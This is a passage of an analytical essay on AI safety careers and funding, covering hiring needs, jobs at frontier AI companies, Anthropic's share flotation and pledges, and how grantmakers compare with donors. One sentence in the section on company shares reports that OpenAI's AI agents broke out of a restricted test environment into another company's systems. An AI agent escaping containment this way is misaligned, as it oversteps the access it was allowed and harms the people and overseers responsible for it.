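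80,000 Hours also argues that fieldbuilders multiply their efforts. BlueDot Impact had taught more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 were working full time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven staff.

The 10% is an assumption, though, and the other numbers are hard to reconcile. If the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025, nearly all of them would have to be former BlueDot students, so the two counts probably define the field differently. 80,000 Hours is also a fieldbuilding organisation, so it has an obvious reason to think well of the work. The hiring evidence is more persuasive than this calculation, and suggests that someone able to run a training programme or manage researchers will add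 more than another beginner who needs a mentor. Recruiting more beginners could make the shortage of mentors worse.

### Policy and information security

There is much less evidence about hiring in policy. Roughly 15 to 20 fellowships train people for policy work, and perhaps a few hundred people complete them each year. The fullest public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023. More recent, unpublished information suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policy.

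80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* supports the last point, reporting far more open roles than qualified people because most policy organisations need more staff who can read a machine learning paper, follow a computer chip supply chain or assess a report on a model's abilities. Engineers willing to learn how government works may therefore find it easier to get a policy job than a research post. The same conclusion doesn't follow for political science graduates, who would also have to live in Washington or Brussels for many posts.

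Information security is the other field where existing expertise matters a lot. Security specialists make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal an AI model or break into the systems that run it. Nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required security skills, according to one recent analysis. The charity chooses which vacancies to list, so the share among all jobs at these companies may be different. Very few programmes train people for this work.

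80,000 Hours' *AI security* recommends this career to people who have security experience or can gain it quickly, and notes that the work still resembles ordinary information security. It also reports that Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of severe cybersecurity risks. Models that pose such risks increase the need for defenders but may also take over part of their work, so it is hard to say how long demand for newly trained people will last.

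### Jobs at frontier AI companies

Many of these security jobs, and many research jobs, are at frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours warns against some of these jobs but not all. Other people who worry about AI disagree sharply over whether anyone should take such a job.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gave unusually detailed reasons for taking a job at Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic to help decide what character and principles its model Claude should have. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do.

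He did not think Anthropic was safe. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and believed no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try yet. But since others will continue anyway, he thought it better that Anthropic exists. A frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, publish evidence that others will believe, and support regulation. He added that a particular job at Anthropic could do good even if the company did harm overall.

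Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who had made the same move. Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but he also thinks some kinds of impact are possible only inside a frontier company. He rejects the common idea that all the companies want to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, the others would not slow down just because one cautious company dropped out.

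One opponent tells every software engineer who asks about these jobs not to take them. The opponent argues that the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, that none of them is on course to make it safe, and that nobody who joins now will rise far enough to slow the work from inside. A commenter replied that a company is made up of people, whose beliefs affect what it does. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Another commenter observed that many of Anthropic's employees seem to share Carlsmith's fears, yet the company's lobbying does not appear to reflect those fears.

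Someone who joins a large company to change it should expect their colleagues to change them too. One participant in a related discussion pointed out that most people think they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true on average. Carlsmith accepted that his colleagues, salary and shares might bias him, and he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently.

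He had also worried about being silenced. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself, and he would regard losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. Ordinary employees often have less freedom to speak. A researcher at one company wrote that staff can say a fair amount about the dangers of AI, but that speaking to the media without permission is a serious matter and communications departments often insist on a right to edit podcasts.

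Respected critics who join a company may also make it look safer than it is. Carlsmith published his reservations partly to prevent this. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) extends the concern to the whole movement, which he thinks has grown too close to the companies.

Some of the criticism now comes from former employees. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had publicly resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, although he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well. According to a second Fortune (2026) article, he appealed mainly to researchers still at the companies, asking them to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. Late in 2026, Wiblin also urged company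 staff to reassess their roles.

Neither appeal requires Carlsmith to have been wrong in 2025, since a job can stop being worthwhile as the technology and the company change. But his reasons apply to few other people. He had a public record of his views, a role in deciding how Claude should behave, and a written list of doubts that he could check later. A security engineer who prevents the theft of a model can also do good without much influence over the company. A junior engineer who makes the models more capable has neither Carlsmith's advantages nor the security engineer's, and the opponent's advice to stay away is probably right for that person.

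## Money from AI companies and the value of a donor, 2025 to 2026

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' August 2026 career review, *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient shared the 2025 figure privately with the reviewer and had not published it. If that figure is right, Coefficient gave more than 40 times as much in 2025 as all donors gave in 2017.

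Growth like this makes each extra dollar less valuable. If every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does 40% as much good when the field spends $1 billion a year as when it spends $400 million. The real drop is probably smaller, because the field has also gained people and projects that can use money.

Much more money may follow. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's founders and staff and the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that controls OpenAI) could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both companies were on the stock market. The lower figure is a tenth of the roughly $370 billion they together hold for charity, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. To reach $100 billion, the companies' valuations would have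 to double and the share given away each year would have to rise to about 13.5%.

A tenth is already generous, since American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year. Ransohoff's totals also cover every cause. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported that the foundation would grant $1 billion over the following year. Its concerns include lost jobs as well as safety, and it has hired a Coefficient employee to lead its work on preventing disease. Even so, a 5% share of $37 billion would give AI safety nearly $2 billion, well above what Coefficient planned for 2026.

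### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, went through the company's charitable promises four days later. At the offer price of $83 a share they come to about $248 billion:

| | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put the shares into a company it wholly owns | No timetable for grants |
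| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | An estimate of what staff have pledged and what Anthropic would add | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Revocable and not legally binding | Up to a year after the flotation, some of it sooner |

None of this money has been granted yet. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and many employees cannot give away most of their shares before then either. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors take the tax relief now and choose the charities later, with no minimum yearly payout. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes a historian of philanthropy as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

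Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of about 5,300 Anthropic employees at $232 billion, roughly ten times their estimated pledges.

Anthropic has promised smaller sums, but they are closer to reaching recipients. It pledged $50 million for charities around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local groups. It committed $200 million to work on how AI affects jobs, and $150 million to a scheme that places young workers in non-profits. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation is political spending rather than charity, but it is the only one of these commitments that has much to do with preventing a catastrophe.

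The flotation has so far changed AI safety organisations' expectations more than their budgets. The promised shares now have a market price, and their holders have dates after which they can sell.

### Why money waits for people

Deciding where the money goes involves checking applicants' records with people who have worked with them and, when the field needs an organisation that does not exist, finding a founder for it. In March 2026 a former Coefficient grantmaker guessed, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full time. If they distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million on average.

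80,000 Hours quotes a similar estimate from Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance. He estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he says, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

Compare this with a donor who gives $125,000 a year, as the software engineer Jeff Kaufman did in 80,000 Hours' example. The grantmaker moves 240 times as much. But that ratio treats the $30 million as lost without the grantmaker, when it is only late. A fairer comparison counts what the delay costs:

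*advantage of the grantmaker = money moved × share of its value lost in a year's delay ÷ yearly donation*

If a year's delay reduces the money's value by a tenth, the grantmaker adds $3 million and the advantage falls to 24 to 1. The tenth is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. It could be lower, because invested money earns a return during the delay. It could also be much higher. For someone who expects safety work to make a difference for only three more years, a year's delay might remove a third of the value, which would make the ratio 80 to 1.

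Some opportunities also disappear during the wait. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and started a new organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

The calculation overstates the advantage of grantmaking in other ways. 80,000 Hours notes that a junior grantmaker outside Coefficient will probably not move $30 million. One who moves $3 million has an advantage of only 2.4 to 1 on the same assumption. The comparison also applies only to people who get the job, and even entry-level jobs are hard to get. Muehlhauser wrote that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university and named four colleagues as examples, but a commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

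Muehlhauser was also advertising vacancies when he gave these figures. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, and a former Coefficient employee wrote the grantmaking review and interviewed Coefficient staff for it. 80,000 Hours discloses all this, and says other major funders told it they were also short of grantmakers. The shortage is probably real, but nearly everyone describing it has a reason to want more applicants.

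### If there is so much money, why do good organisations need more?

One reader asked this under Muehlhauser's advertisement and named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million immediately: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups like these because common sense suggests the groups are good and short of money. If that works, Coefficient could do the same, but if such quick judgements are unreliable, the fund may be doing harm.

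Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes can still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It became able to spend more soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is already waiting for Coefficient to assess it, and no one has the time.

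More grantmakers at Coefficient would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reassessments. They wouldn't help an organisation that needs a second funder, because the money would still come from Coefficient. That organisation needs another donor. If a project falls below Coefficient's standard, the case for donating depends on whether the donor has a good reason to disagree.

So donors are still useful, but that doesn't mean Coefficient is wrong to want staff. Muehlhauser added that his new recruits would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to build it, which takes far longer than answering applications. He has argued elsewhere that the world needs organisations to investigate AI accidents and check companies' safety claims. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks many such projects could get substantial funding if people were willing to start them.

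METR's backlog of projects, which Todd described to Qureshi as a reason to donate, is harder to interpret. If METR is turning away good researchers because it can't pay them, or losing them to AI companies that pay more, a donation will help. If it has funded positions it can't fill, the donation will add to its unspent money. The reader who thought METR could use another $10 million evidently believed money was the obstacle. A donor can ask METR whether a gift now would lead to a hire this year.

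### Do the companies' shares compromise the field?

Much of the new money would come from shares in the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to watch. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient, whose money comes overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. TNW is concerned about AI shares funding such work instead, because the budget for checking AI companies would shrink if those shares fell.

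Williams accuses effective altruists of growing too close to the companies and being too open to handing the future to AI, and he wants "humanists" to take over the lead. Others worry about a process that requires no bad faith. People who own Anthropic shares will tend to prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business, such as those that test models or study alignment, over groups that want to stop the company. If the first kind grows and the second does not, the field will become friendlier to Anthropic even if no one changes their mind.

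Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, replies, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He thinks philanthropists are well placed to build safeguards because governments move more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic, but Pollard reports that they moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

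That removes the most obvious conflict, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The reply also does not cover Anthropic's employees, who will soon be large donors too.

Coefficient's money also hasn't stopped 80,000 Hours from criticising Anthropic. Late in 2026 Rob Wiblin accused the company of promoting a federal bill that would make dangerous training harder to stop, and he recommended being "a pain in the ass" to AI companies as a career. This is good evidence against the idea that the money buys silence. It is weaker evidence about what will happen when charities depend directly on money from Anthropic's staff, because few do yet.

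### What a small donor can still do

Because of these worries, small donors can offer something that Coefficient cannot. Eight people giving $125,000 each can fund a group with a $1 million budget without any of them owning shares in an AI company. Their money matters most to campaigners who want to halt the development of more advanced AI, and to work that Good Ventures no longer supports. It can also help a testing organisation with a large grant show that it does not rely on one source of funding.

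Small donors can also act quickly, as Todd pointed out in 2024, and an answer a week earlier can decide whether an applicant takes a full-time job instead. Early grants need not be large. Coefficient first gave $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, which was then a side project of students connected with Stanford. It trained five people in its first round. Two donors like Kaufman could have paid for it, but they would have had to find it first and pick it out from all the student projects that came to nothing.

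Political campaigns are another opening for individual donors, because foundations cannot fund them. American law limits what one person may give directly to a candidate for federal office, so an engineer can give a candidate as much as a billionaire can. Engineers lose this advantage with independent political groups, which can accept unlimited sums. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action equals a year's giving from 320 donors who each give $125,000.

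For most of these opportunities, it is better to give soon. If Anthropic's employees start donating large amounts in 2027, a gift made before then will reach the field while money is scarcer. Groups that refuse company wealth may stay short of money for longer.

### 80,000 Hours' advice in late 2026

80,000 Hours did not change its basic position after the flotation. In late November 2026 it still told readers, in the introduction to its guide, that earning to give "should be on the shortlist for some of our readers". The full guide, as of September, adds that earning to give is not typically the best way to make a difference. 80,000 Hours thinks it suits people who would do very well in a high-paying job and have no equally good alternative, and people who already have such a job and do not want to leave. It also suggests earning to give to people who are very unsure which problem matters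 most, or who want to help a field that needs money more than people. It expects people who earn to give to donate 20% to 50% of their salary.

This continuity is weak evidence of how 80,000 Hours judges the new money, because much of the guide is older than the money. It still describes Sam Bankman-Fried as charged with fraud, though he has since been convicted. Better evidence of 80,000 Hours' current thinking about AI is its grantmaking review, which argues that the field needs dozens more grantmakers. In May, Todd recommended donating as something people can do without changing careers.

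The guide also recommends looking for employers that match donations. Anthropic now offers an unusually large match, adding three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for every share a newer employee pledges. With the match, a pledge of $125,000 in shares directs $500,000 to charity if the employee is longer-serving and $250,000 if the employee is newer. But under the guide's rule, no match can justify taking a harmful job, and people who worry about AI disagree about which jobs at Anthropic are harmful.

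The advice suits an engineer well if they work at an ordinary software company, enjoy the work and have no good offer from an AI safety organisation. It does not suit someone who has just received an offer from a grantmaker and is thinking of staying in finance to donate $125,000 a year, unless they expect to be bad at the new job or miserable in it.
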